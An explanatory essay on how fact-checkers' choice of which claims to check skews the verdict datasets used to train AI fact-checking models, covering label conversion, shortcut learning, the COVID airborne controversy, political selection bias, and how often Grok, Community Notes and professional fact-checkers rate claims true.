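# How the choice of claims to fact-check skews what AI models learn about truth

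## From a public claim to a label that a model learns from

Fact-checking means investigating whether a public statement is true and publishing the result. Newspapers and magazines have long checked their own articles before printing them. Independent organisations that check what other people say first appeared in the United States in the early 2000s, and the practice spread to many other countries in the 2010s. These organisations produce a growing stock of verdicts, which are ratings such as "true", "false" or "not enough evidence". Each verdict applies to a claim, a statement about the world that evidence can support or refute.

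Researchers also collect these verdicts by the thousand to train and test AI models that judge claims. Fact-checkers mostly choose statements that are spreading, harmful or suspicious, rather than a random sample, and most of the verdicts they publish are some version of "false". A model that learns from this material may come to treat a claim as false because people dispute it, whatever the evidence shows.

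### One claim, several verdicts

In late March 2020, Facebook users were sharing a graphic that said "COVID-19 is confirmed as airborne and remain 8 hrs in air!" and that everyone now had to wear a mask everywhere. Several readers emailed it to Rappler, a Philippine news site that publishes fact-checks, and a Facebook monitoring tool flagged at least six posts containing it. Rappler's reporter summarised the claim as the virus being "confirmed" to be airborne and rated it false. The reporter relied on the World Health Organization's (WHO) position that the virus spread mainly through droplets, and acknowledged studies pointing to airborne spread but called them inconclusive.

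Other fact-checkers recorded the same idea differently. Putterman (2020), in *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours*, worded the claim for the American site PolitiFact as a statement about the virus staying in the air for eight hours and about compulsory masks, and rated it false. A second Philippine organisation, VERA Files, examined President Rodrigo Duterte's remark that COVID-19 was airborne. Its article, *Duterte's claim that COVID-19 is airborne needs context* (2020), has a headline milder than "false", but the opening sentence describes the remark as inaccurate. So before any model is involved, a fact-checker has chosen which claim to investigate and how to word it. "Airborne", "confirmed as airborne" and "airborne for eight hours" are different claims and may warrant different verdicts.

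### From the verdict to a dataset

Many fact-checkers attach a machine-readable summary to the article, in a format called ClaimReview, so that search engines and researchers can find the claim and the verdict without interpreting the prose. Google's guide for publishers, *Fact check (ClaimReview) structured data*, gives the example of an imaginary page about the claim "The world is flat". Its ClaimReview entry holds that sentence, a score of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the word "False". Google requires only a short summary of the claim (preferably under 75 characters), a rating and a link to the article, which is where the evidence remains. The date and author of the claim are optional, and no field on Google's list records why the fact-checker chose the claim. *How we spoke to 77 fact checkers* describes a 2019 campaign by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which helped 21 of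 those organisations start using the format.

To build the *FACTors* dataset, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) gathered 118,112 fact-checks in English from the websites of 39 organisations. Where a page carried ClaimReview data, they gave it priority over the text of the page. Where a site had neither ClaimReview data nor a clearly marked claim and verdict, they used the page's title and description. Because each organisation has its own vocabulary for verdicts, they converted the verdicts to six ratings: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. For example, one fact-checker rated the claim that HAARP, an American research facility, caused floods in Spain and New Mexico as "Incorrect", which the dataset records as "False".

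Converting fact-checkers' verdicts into standard ratings involves a good deal of guesswork. The team mapped 68 common verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks. For the other 39 percent or so, they trained a language model to predict the rating from the article, and they reviewed the 1,564 lowest-confidence predictions by hand. The model was right on 84.9 percent of held-out examples. Some of the labels that a later model would learn from are therefore another model's predictions of what a fact-checker concluded.

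Dataset builders also differ in how they handle claims that nobody could settle. *FakeCovid* (2020), a collection of fact-checks from the first months of the pandemic, reserves "False" for demonstrably false statements, but its "Partially False" label includes statements "not backed by evidence". *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) puts claims that lack evidence under "Other" and excludes them, along with true claims, because it studies misinformation. That leaves 1,500 tweets, of which 1,274 are false and 226 partially false. This is a reasonable design for studying how falsehoods spread, but the dataset would not work for training a model to judge truth, because none of its tweets are labeled true.

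*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a more careful dataset of 4,568 claims taken from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators answered questions about each claim using evidence from the web and gave it one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Their agreement on verdicts was 0.619, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so they sometimes disagreed even with the evidence in front of them. Researchers still train on these claims, including for *OpenFC* (2026), a system that searches the open web before giving a verdict.

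### What a model does with a claim

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It turns the words of a claim into numbers, computes a score for each possible verdict and returns the verdict with the highest score. During training it processes thousands of labelled claims, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings so that the highest-scoring verdict matches the label more often. This procedure gives the classifier no information about why a claim has its label. Some classifiers receive only the text of the claim. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) identify several early systems of this type and object that surface patterns cannot expose well-presented misinformation.

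A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then to follow instructions. A user can ask it whether a claim is true. Unless it has a search tool, it answers from what it learned in training, which may include the relevant facts, published fact-checks and much argument about both.

A retrieve-then-verify system searches the web or a stored collection for relevant passages, then passes them with the claim to a model, which decides whether they support or refute it. Retrieval can improve accuracy a lot. In a comparison on 500 AVeriTeC claims in *ClaimCheck* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o, by now an old model, gave the right verdict 53.2 percent of the time with no evidence, while InFact, which used the same model with stored web pages, reached 72.4 percent. But the verdict can be no better than the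 passages. Guo and colleagues point out that most such systems trust their sources without checking them, so "true" comes to mean "agrees with what the search returned". They therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted".

### Shortcut learning

A model's agreement with the labels in a test set is evidence of good judgement only if the model could not have achieved it another way, and often it could. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

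One of their examples is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, and the network had learned to recognise which hospital system a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that appeared in the image. It could then predict pneumonia fairly well from the local rate of the disease while learning little about what pneumonia looks like. It performed surprisingly poorly on scans from hospitals that were new to it.

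Testing on new scans from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the token predicts the diagnosis there too. A larger dataset would not necessarily fix it either, since Geirhos and colleagues find that very large collections still contain many opportunities for such shortcuts. In a collection of fact-checks, signs that people dispute a claim could be a shortcut like the metal token. A model that relied on them would score well on other fact-checks but badly on disputed claims that are true and undisputed claims that are false.

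### A contested claim that held up

In early 2020, WHO and many scientists disagreed about whether COVID-19 is airborne. At a press conference on 11 February, the head of WHO said that the new virus was airborne, then corrected himself and explained that he had used "the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of the controversy, reproduces the exchange. By late March, WHO was campaigning against the idea. Its notice of 29 March, *Coronavirus* (2020), called the message "COVID-19 is airborne" incorrect, said that the droplets were too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to stay a metre apart.

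*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes how WHO gradually dropped its resistance to the idea that COVID-19 is airborne. WHO first conceded that airborne spread was possible but unlikely. It began to promote ventilation in November 2020, and on 30 April 2021 it acknowledged that aerosols, particles small enough to float, were important, though it still avoided the word "airborne". It adopted the word on 23 December 2021 in an update to *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19): How is it transmitted?* (2021), which accepted airborne transmission at short range and also at long range, in crowded or badly ventilated rooms.

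Part of the disagreement was about vocabulary. In April 2020 PolitiFact warned against using "airborne" loosely for a disease that did not seem comparable to measles. CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens* reports that an international group later had to negotiate common terms for pathogens that travel "through the air". But WHO's physical account also changed. In March 2020 it said that droplets fall quickly to the floor, and by December 2021 it said that aerosols hang in the air and drift beyond conversational distance. The fact-checkers' verdicts hold up better than WHO's notice. Airborne spread was not "confirmed" when Rappler published, and nothing that came later supported the eight-hour figure or the universal mask rule. The danger is that a dataset will keep the label "false" but shorten the claim to its core, that the virus is airborne.

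In the spring of 2020 the bare statement "COVID-19 is airborne" had four properties that are easy to mistake for falsity:

| Property | What it means | "COVID-19 is airborne", spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked | A fact-checker chose to investigate the claim and published a verdict | Yes, by VERA Files among others |
| Contested | People publicly dispute or doubt the claim, whether or not it is true | Yes: WHO denied it and many scientists affirmed it |
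| Suspicious-looking | The wording, topic or source resembles that of known falsehoods | Yes, in the viral graphic with its exclamation marks |
| Unproven | The available evidence does not settle the matter | Yes, on Rappler's reading of the studies |
| False | The world is not as the claim describes it | No, by WHO's later account |

Fact-checkers sometimes have to move a claim from one row to another. In September 2020 a guest on Fox News said that the virus that causes COVID-19 was man-made in a laboratory. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, gave the statement PolitiFact's harshest rating, "Pants on Fire", citing researchers who held that the virus's genetic structure ruled out manipulation. On 17 May 2021 PolitiFact withdrew the fact-check because other experts now disputed the researchers' assertion more widely. The editors described the claim as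 "unsupported by evidence and in dispute", without calling it true.

Existing datasets do not reflect such a correction unless someone updates them. *Not cool, calm or collected* (2023) describes a collection of COVID-19 tweets in which support for the laboratory-leak theory, a broader idea than deliberate manufacture, counts as misinformation, and warns that those labels may need correcting. Many datasets lack the information needed to make such corrections. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) surveys datasets of claims and finds that much of the data lacks the date when someone made or checked the claim, so a user cannot tell whether a label was right at the time. One study of repeated debunks, *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021), explicitly assumes that a claim once rated false stays false.

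### Four forms of the "contested means false" rule

A model that has picked up the rule "contested means false" could apply it in four ways, which differ in where the cue sits.

- (a) The model expects anything submitted for checking to be false. The cue is the request itself. Asked to fact-check a dull and accurate sentence about rainfall, the model would still incline toward "false".
- (b) The model relies on wording, topic or speaker. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, found that the word "plandemic" appears almost exclusively with misinformation, and they hid such keywords during training so that their model would not lean on them. A true sentence containing the word would be at risk from a model without that precaution.
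- (c) The model judges a true statement false because it resembles a known debunked one. By July 2020 WHO had admitted that airborne spread in public places was possible, while a rumour that WHO had said the virus "remains in the air for 8 hours" was still going round. VERA Files' *No, WHO did NOT say the COVID-19 virus is airborne* (2020) keeps the two apart. A model that matched on resemblance would reject both.
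- (d) The model treats a dispute or a fact-check in the retrieved evidence as a refutation. A search on airborne spread can still turn up WHO's notice of March 2020, and a system using this form of the rule would answer "refuted" without weighing the notice's reasons or noticing its date.

Form (d) requires retrieved evidence, so it cannot occur in a classifier that receives only the claim. All four forms can occur in a retrieve-then-verify system built on a large language model. Relying on a fact-check is sound when the article contains good evidence and addresses the same claim, so a correct answer of "false" does not by itself show whether a model used that evidence or only the fact that the claim was disputed.

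## How fact-checkers choose which claims to check

Signs that a claim is disputed can work as a shortcut for labelling it false only if most of the disputed claims in a dataset are false. That depends largely on how fact-checkers choose their claims, and they have to be very selective. Full Fact (2025) says its team can review only a tiny fraction of the interviews, parliamentary debates, articles and posts that appear each day. Fact-checkers gather candidate claims, discard those that are uncheckable or unimportant, research some of the rest and then decide whether to publish. A preference for false claims can enter at any of these stages.

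### Where candidate claims come from

At Full Fact, one person follows senior politicians' morning interviews while colleagues on a rota search newspapers, websites and social media. Readers also suggest claims. Software monitors transcripts of broadcasts and podcasts, and is particularly useful for spotting claims that match ones the team has already checked. Full Fact has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases, and each new correction takes little work because the research is already done. So a known falsehood is easier to find and write up than a new claim that might be true.

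Social media companies also suggest claims to check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays outside fact-checkers to rate posts. Cazzamatta (2025) explains in *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* that Meta assembles a pool of possibly false posts using reports from users, how fast posts spread and patterns in their language. Fact-checkers can ignore these suggestions, but Meta has already flagged every post in the pool as possibly false.

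Researchers have also built programs that score sentences for "check-worthiness", meaning how much they deserve a fact-checker's time. The programs learn from sentences that people have labelled, and the labelling instructions can make being disputed, or even false, a reason to call a claim check-worthy. *MultiCW* (2026), a multilingual dataset, defines a claim as check-worthy if it matters for public policy, health, safety or well-being, or if it is disputed or likely to cause debate. Its example for the second criterion is "Global warming is a hoax." *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which looks for check-worthy claims in hate speech, includes hoaxes and "provably false claims" in its definition, so an annotator who follows it is already partly judging truth.

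Commercial tools can have the same aim. Logically Facts designed the "urgency score" in its software to maximise the rate at which users find new misleading content. Full Fact instead uses a language model to remove some types of claim and then sorts the rest by topic, without guessing whether they are true. It is unclear how much such tools affect what gets published. Interviews with 23 fact-checkers in *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) suggest that most prioritising is still ad hoc.

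### Which claims survive the filters

The broadest evidence on selection comes from Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, who interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles that more than 20 organisations in eight countries published in 2022. A claim had to pass three tests before anything else counted:

- Checkability: the claim is a statement of fact, which rules out opinions.
- Verifiability: the fact-checker has enough data and resources to settle it.
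- Virality: the claim has already spread so widely that a correction will not give it a larger audience.

Fact-checkers then weighed the prominence of the people involved, timeliness, relevance and requests from readers. Independent organisations gave more weight to readers' requests, while news agencies and the fact-checking desks of established media gave more weight to timeliness. Falsity is not among these criteria. But Cazzamatta asked which pieces of *inaccurate* information fact-checkers consider worth checking, and all the articles were debunks, so the study cannot show how fact-checkers treat a viral, important claim that looks true.

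In a separate sample of 860 articles from four European news agencies, Cazzamatta counted how often different reasons for choosing a claim appeared in the text. Signs that the claim had gone viral appeared in 82.7 percent of articles at the Spanish agency EFE and in all of those from the Chilean and Argentine desks of Agence France-Presse (AFP). They appeared in 23.5 percent at the German agency dpa, probably because dpa reports such details less often. Readers' requests appeared most often at AFP's Brazilian desk, in 15.8 percent of articles, and never at Reuters or dpa.

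Potential harm is the criterion that fact-checkers stress most. Full Fact's *How we fact check* gives priority to the claims with the most potential to harm people's lives. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes a more systematic way to judge this, which fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024. The user asks three questions in order:

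1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding? A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane would not.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm? One believer was enough for the armed attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that followed the "Pizzagate" rumour, but a boycott that hurts a large company takes thousands.
3. Do the believers have the means and the motivation to act on it, either now or after hearing it repeatedly?

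Answering the first question requires judging a claim false, or at least strongly suspecting it is, so the model mostly ranks false claims. If people wrongly think an accurate claim is false, that counts as a tiny addition to undue distrust, although rejecting a true health warning can also do specific harm.

Fact-checkers also publish for reasons other than harm. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) applied the model to 112 Full Fact articles examining material that AI may have generated or altered. They judged that 46 of the claims had substantive potential to contribute to specific harms. The other 66 had little or none, most often because too few people believed them or because the topic was trivial. Such material may not be typical, but the results suggest that even an organisation that puts harm first publishes many fact-checks for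 other reasons.

### Why debunking wins out

Some of the criteria Full Fact uses to choose claims apply only to false ones, though true claims can also be viral, prominent and important. Full Fact considers how wrong or misleading a claim is, whether it can get the claim corrected, and whether the claim illustrates a type of misinformation or the tactics of the people who spread it. It also says it lacks the resources to write about every *incorrect* claim it sees, which suggests that it has already set aside many true claims before it makes its final choice.

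Decisions about what to publish skew the sample further. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, three of whom work at Full Fact, acknowledge that fact-checkers abandon some investigations that prove inconclusive or uncover no misinformation. They warn that this biases published fact-checks toward false or misleading claims and toward clear-cut cases. Medical research has a similar problem when trials that find no effect go unpublished. The abandoned checks are a serious loss for training a model, because claims that looked suspicious enough to investigate and then held up could teach it to tell suspicious claims from false ones.

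### From politicians to viral posts

Fact-checking began largely as a way to hold politicians to account. Over the past decade, much of it has shifted to rumours from anonymous accounts, a change scholars call the "debunking turn". *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (2026) uses interviews and a survey to examine how fact-checkers in the European Union see this change. Many scholars associate the shift with the paid fact-checking programme Meta launched in 2016, which grew to include more than 100 organisations. Meta does not let its partners rate politicians' posts, claims or advertisements, citing free expression and respect for the democratic process.

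The news agencies that Cazzamatta studied were all Meta partners, and between 88 and 100 percent of their fact-checks dealt with online rumours rather than statements by public figures. Only 1.3 percent of the misinformation that Reuters checked concerned domestic politics, even though Britain had three prime ministers that year. Some fact-checkers got around Meta's rule against rating politicians' posts by finding ordinary users who repeated a politician's falsehood and rating their posts instead. A dataset built from such ratings may attribute the claim to an obscure account rather than to the politician who made it famous.

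The type of target also affects the verdicts. Dpa, which covered domestic politics more than Reuters or EFE did, labelled only 54.6 percent of its checks "false" or "partially false", compared with about 90 percent or more at the others. It often explained what was wrong without giving a rating. Cazzamatta attributes this to the complexity of political claims. A doctored photograph is easier to call false than a misleading statistic, so a shift toward checking viral posts probably leads to more verdicts of "false".

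It is harder to say how much of the shift Meta caused. Most of the agencies began fact-checking only after the programme started, which fits the idea that its money mattered. But journalism was shrinking and public debate was moving online in the same years, and some fact-checkers find that viral posts take less time to check than political claims. Partners also kept checking politicians. In *When politicians make claims, we are journalists*, more than 70 percent of the EU respondents who worked in Meta's programme said their organisation did so often or very often, though the survey had only 23 EU respondents in all. They published these checks on their own sites, where Meta's rule does not apply.

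Meta ended the programme in the United States in early 2025, citing political bias among fact-checkers. Neither study can show whether American fact-checkers then went back to checking politicians, since one covers European agencies in 2022 and the other covers fact-checkers in the EU.

### The dispute over political selection

Fact-checkers were accused of bias long before Meta's decision. In 2013, the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers make subjective choices, particularly about what to check. This matters because a count of verdicts describes a politician's honesty only if the checked statements are a fair sample of everything the politician said. Fact-checkers reply that they follow the news. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, has said that it chooses claims using news judgement and tries to balance its checks between the parties.

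According to *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025), PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats from January 2009 to January 2013. It rated 69 percent of the Republican statements and 56 percent of the Democratic ones false, if "half true" counts as false. Defenders of fact-checkers infer from these numbers that Republicans said more false things, while critics infer that PolitiFact went looking for Republican falsehoods.

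The count cannot decide between them. Suppose that two parties each make 1,000 statements and that a fact-checker publishes 100 verdicts on each. For Party A, 60 of the verdicts are "false", and for Party B, 40 are. At least two very different situations would produce that record:

| Situation | Party | False statements made | True statements made | False statements checked | True statements checked |
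|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A is less accurate, and the fact-checker checks one statement in ten | A | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| | B | 400 | 600 | 40 | 60 |
| The parties are equally accurate, and the fact-checker picks unevenly | A | 500 | 500 | 60 | 40 |
| | B | 500 | 500 | 40 | 60 |

The two situations produce identical published verdicts and differ only in the statements that nobody checked. More fact-checks chosen in the same way would not help tell them apart. Someone would have to check a random sample of each party's statements, or find another measure of accuracy that does not depend on fact-checkers' choices.

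The apparent direction of the imbalance also depends on what researchers count. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues) looked at which politicians claims mentioned, rather than who made the claims. It covered 35,014 claims rated between 2008 and 2023 by PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for checking rumours. False claims were 88.1 percent more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5 percent less likely to mention Republicans. This too could reflect the rumours in circulation, the fact-checkers' choices or both.

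Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, avoided part of the problem by including politicians whom nobody had checked. They recorded how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Most members received no checks, and 20 percent of all members received 90 percent of the total. Senator Bernie Sanders alone received more than all the members from 22 states combined. Party leaders received about two more checks a year than comparable colleagues, and members with more news coverage also received more. Being a Republican made almost no difference, adding an estimated 0.03 checks a year (95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16).

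This is good evidence that PolitiFact did not check Republican members of Congress more often simply for being Republican, but weaker evidence on the question Uscinski and Butler raised. Greene and colleagues counted checks without looking at the verdicts, and conclude that selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures derived from fact-checks. But a fact-checker could check two senators equally often and still choose one senator's most doubtful remarks and the other's safest. The study also leaves out presidents, governors and commentators, and covers a later period than the lopsided PolitiFact count. Prominence may explain some of that earlier gap, since the 2012 presidential race included a contested Republican primary and no comparable Democratic one.

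### What an impartial lie-seeker would find

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois tried to work out what pattern of verdicts each possible motive of a fact-checker would produce. In their model, two politicians compete for votes on an issue, and at least one of them has a true fact to offer. A politician without a true fact can admit it or make one up. When both offer a fact, the fact-checker can check only one, and the check always reveals the truth. A politician caught lying loses the election and suffers an extra "shame cost". The impartial fact-checker is a "lie-seeker", who gets the same reward for exposing a false fact from either side.

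Suppose the Republican lacks a true fact on 30 percent of issues and the Democrat on 15 percent. If both always made up the missing fact, the lie-seeker would check only Republicans. But a Republican who was certain to be checked would stop inventing facts, and the lie-seeker would then have no reason to check Republicans. Their behaviour stabilises only when the Republican and the Democrat are equally likely to be lying. If lying brings little shame, that happens when the Democrat always invents a missing fact and the Republican does so half the time, so that each offers a false fact on 15 percent of issues. The lie-seeker may still check one side more often, but should find the same share of falsehoods on both.

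PolitiFact's shares of 69 and 56 percent are unequal, so Andreottola and Louis-Sidois reject the impartial lie-seeker. Two other motives can fit:

- A mild bias against Democrats. If exposing a Democrat is worth more to the fact-checker, checking Democrats remains worthwhile even when they lie less often. For PolitiFact's shares to balance, exposing a false Democratic claim would have to be worth about 1.23 times as much as exposing a Republican one (0.69 divided by 0.56). A possible reason is that PolitiFact's readers lean left and hear more Democratic claims.
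- A strong bias in favour of Democrats. This fact-checker gains from confirming Democrats' true facts and from exposing Republicans' false ones.

Both explanations hold only if shame is a weak deterrent, and the first also requires that Republicans lack a true fact more often. A bias in either direction could produce the same record.

The argument is less convincing as evidence that PolitiFact was biased at all. It depends on politicians changing their behaviour because they fear being checked, and most members of Congress in the later data had little to fear. The model also assumes that the fact-checker picks claims with the same odds of being false from each side, which critics suspect is untrue. And it equates impartiality with looking for lies, but a fact-checker who chose claims by prominence and reach, as many say they do, could be even-handed and still find unequal shares of false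 claims.

### Fact-checkers choose differently but mostly agree

Selection involves so much judgement that different organisations end up checking different claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2018 study in which Chloe Lim compared how PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker covered the 2016 presidential candidates. Only 10 percent of the statements were checked by both outlets. The two agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in between.

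Lee and colleagues did a much larger comparison, using software to match claims across 11,639 fact-checks from Snopes and 10,710 from PolitiFact. Only 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4 percent, had a match at PolitiFact. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 521 of these. The team read the other 228 by hand and found that 98 differed because of the rating scales, 59 because of a difference in focus, and 57 because the claims were not quite the same. For example, Snopes gave a "false" rating to a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise, while PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because their office budgets had gone up. After accounting for such differences, the team counted one real contradiction.

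Fact-checkers therefore differ much more in which claims they choose than in the verdicts they reach. Datasets from two fact-checkers will contain mostly different claims, but will seldom flatly contradict each other on the claims they share. Some of the low overlap is unsurprising, because there are so many claims to choose from and because Snopes started with rumours and PolitiFact with politicians. Fact-checkers can also pick different claims while sharing a preference for doubtful ones, and most of the fact-checks at the four organisations that Lee and colleagues examined ended in some version of "false".

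The near-perfect agreement is also a best case, because it comes after generous allowances and covers only claims that both organisations chose to check and were able to settle. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study in which Thomas Renault and colleagues gave 188 social media posts to three professional fact-checkers, who agreed with one another only 59.3 percent of the time. Fact-checkers seem to agree less when someone else chooses what they check.

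### How crowds choose their targets

Volunteers and ordinary users also decide what deserves checking, and the social network X offers a way to compare their choices. Volunteers in its Community Notes system choose posts and write notes about them. Users can also reply to a post and ask Grok, X's AI assistant, whether it is true. Wack and Warren collected a sample of these questions from January and February 2026. They then checked whether anyone had written a note on each of the 29,294 posts users had asked about that were still online and were not replies.

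Volunteers who write notes and users who question Grok often chose different posts. Volunteers had written a note on only 15.6 percent of the posts that users asked Grok about. When they did, they usually responded at about the same time as the users, and the first note came before the first question to Grok in 45.5 percent of cases. Volunteers wrote notes on roughly a fifth of the posts about politics, crime or health, but only about one in nine of those about sports or the economy.

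Users' doubts were a poor guide to whether a post was false. When Grok gave a clear answer, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts true. The volunteers were more likely to flag a post as potentially misleading if Grok judged it false. They flagged 25.4 percent of those posts, against 10 percent of the ones it judged true. X may encourage this focus on falsehoods, since it never displays notes that confirm a post. In a setting like this one, a model that treated a user's doubt as evidence that a post was false would be wrong about half the time, though the same rule might do well on professional fact-checks.

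Grok's verdicts are an imperfect measure of truth, but the roughly even split between true and false claims does not seem to depend on them. Wack and Warren used a second AI system, from Perplexity, to judge 600 of the cases. Its verdicts matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones, and using them instead of Grok's put the true share at 50.2 percent. Some users were probably mocking a post rather than doubting it, since about a quarter of the questions looked rhetorical or contained no real question. Leaving those out raised the true share slightly, to 53.2 percent.

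## How often checked claims turn out to be true

Professional fact-checkers rate claims true far less often than Grok does. Using the FACTors dataset, Wack and Warren found that 51.4 percent of Grok's clear answers about posts on X were "true", compared with 8 percent of the fact-checkers' verdicts. Community Notes volunteers judged the post not misleading in 27.3 percent of their notes on the same posts. Differences in how partly true claims were counted explain some of the gap between Grok and the professionals, but not most of it.

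### What users asked and what Grok answered

Wack and Warren took a random 10 percent of the replies on X that tagged Grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". This gave them 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts. They dropped posts that were themselves replies, because volunteers rarely write notes on those, and posts that were no longer online in August 2026. That left 36,675 requests, and they recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of them. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sorted the answers into true, false, mixed or declined. Grok had given a clear "true" or "false" on 19,042 posts. If it had given more than one on the same post, Wack and Warren counted the first.

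Other ways of counting give similar results. If each request is counted separately, the true share falls to 46.9 percent, because false posts drew more requests than true ones. People may be quicker to delete false posts, and 11.5 percent of the posts had disappeared by August. But even if every missing post was false, the true share would still be about 45 percent.

The mocking requests mentioned earlier make little difference either. Claude set aside about a quarter of the requests as sarcastic, which may be too many, since two other studies of similar requests put the humorous share at roughly 5 and 10 percent, though they counted differently.

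### How well Grok's verdicts stand in for the truth

The share of posts that Grok rates true can be accurate even if Grok misjudges some posts, as long as it rates true posts false as often as it rates false posts true. If it makes one of these errors more often than the other, the share will be too high or too low.

Wack and Warren had two people read 100 of Grok's answers to see whether Claude had sorted them correctly. When Claude and a human reader both chose "true" or "false", they agreed 96 to 97 percent of the time. Claude used "mixed" more often than the people did, and both people found a higher share of "true" answers than Claude did. The check did not test whether Grok was right.

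The comparison with Perplexity's verdicts, described earlier, is more useful for that. If Perplexity is right wherever it gave a clear answer, the true share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*),

where *p* is Grok's true share, *a* is the fraction of its "true" verdicts that Perplexity confirmed (0.842), and *b* is the fraction of its "false" verdicts that Perplexity confirmed (0.798). The first term counts the posts that Grok correctly called true, and the second adds the true posts that it wrongly called false. Counting by request, this gives 0.469 × 0.842 + 0.531 × 0.202, or the 50.2 percent mentioned earlier, with a 95 percent interval of 46.3 to 54.3. The same calculation for posts gives about 53 percent. So Grok seems to lean slightly toward "false", if it leans at all.

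However, two AI systems can make the same mistakes, and professional fact-checkers agreed with Grok much less often. In the study by Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3, an earlier version, matched a fact-checker's rating only 57.9 percent of the time. But the fact-checkers, who could also choose "uncertain", agreed with one another hardly more often, so the low agreement may be due more to the difficulty of the posts than to Grok. It is safer to describe the 51.4 percent result as "roughly half".

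### Why X never displays a note that confirms a post

A volunteer who writes a Community Note on X must classify the post as either potentially misleading or not misleading. Other volunteers then rate the note, and an algorithm combines their ratings. X displays the note under the post only if the note earns the status "Helpful".

Wack and Warren read the published code and found two rules that can give a note "Helpful" status. Neither applies to notes classified as "not misleading", whatever their ratings, while the rules for rejecting notes apply to both "misleading" and "not misleading" notes. Volunteers wrote 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them. In the full archive of 3.1 million notes, 19.6 percent are "not misleading". Only two of those have "Helpful" status, compared with 267,538 of the notes that call a post misleading, and both are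 left over from a 2021 pilot.

X stopped giving "not misleading" notes any status in March 2022, explaining that raters often thought the post did not need a note. Later that year it began assigning them statuses again, except for "Helpful", which its documentation says it plans to allow too. The ratings support X's explanation only in part. In 2022, raters found "not misleading" notes helpful in 43.4 percent of ratings, compared with 58 percent for other notes. But when they rejected a "not misleading" note, they gave "note not needed" as a reason only 11.2 percent of the time, compared with 49.4 percent for notes that called a post misleading.

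A dataset built from displayed notes would therefore contain no confirmations. The undisplayed notes would not be a reliable source of true claims either, because volunteers wrote almost as many "not misleading" notes on posts that Grok judged false (1,037) as on posts it judged true (1,046). Some of these volunteers may have been defending a post against someone else's criticism.

A displayed note does not always mean that the post is false. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok judged true. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify these notes, without a human check, and it classified 37.4 percent as not disputing the post's central claim. In those notes, the writers objected to the post's framing, added context, corrected a detail or pointed out that the claim had gone out of date. Anyone who treated "misleading" as "false" would probably mislabel many of these posts.

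### True verdicts from professional fact-checkers

The 8 percent figure for professionals covers the 115,952 claims in FACTors, the dataset of Altuncu and colleagues, with a verdict of true, partially true, false or misleading. It is an average over organisations of very different sizes, from one with 96 fact-checks in the dataset to one with 20,977. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median true share was 1.1 percent.

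Wack and Warren found that true verdicts fell from 13 percent of fact-checkers' output in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. Newer organisations that give few true verdicts account for some of the drop, but the share also fell, to 7 percent, among organisations already active by 2018.

PolitiFact's verdicts suggest that the decline began earlier. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's figures imply that PolitiFact rated about 36 percent of Republican and Democratic statements "True" or "Mostly True" from January 2009 to January 2013. Lee and colleagues found that those two ratings made up only 11 percent of PolitiFact's fact-checks from January 2016 to August 2022. Only the later figure includes viral posts, so one would expect a drop given the shift toward checking online rumours.

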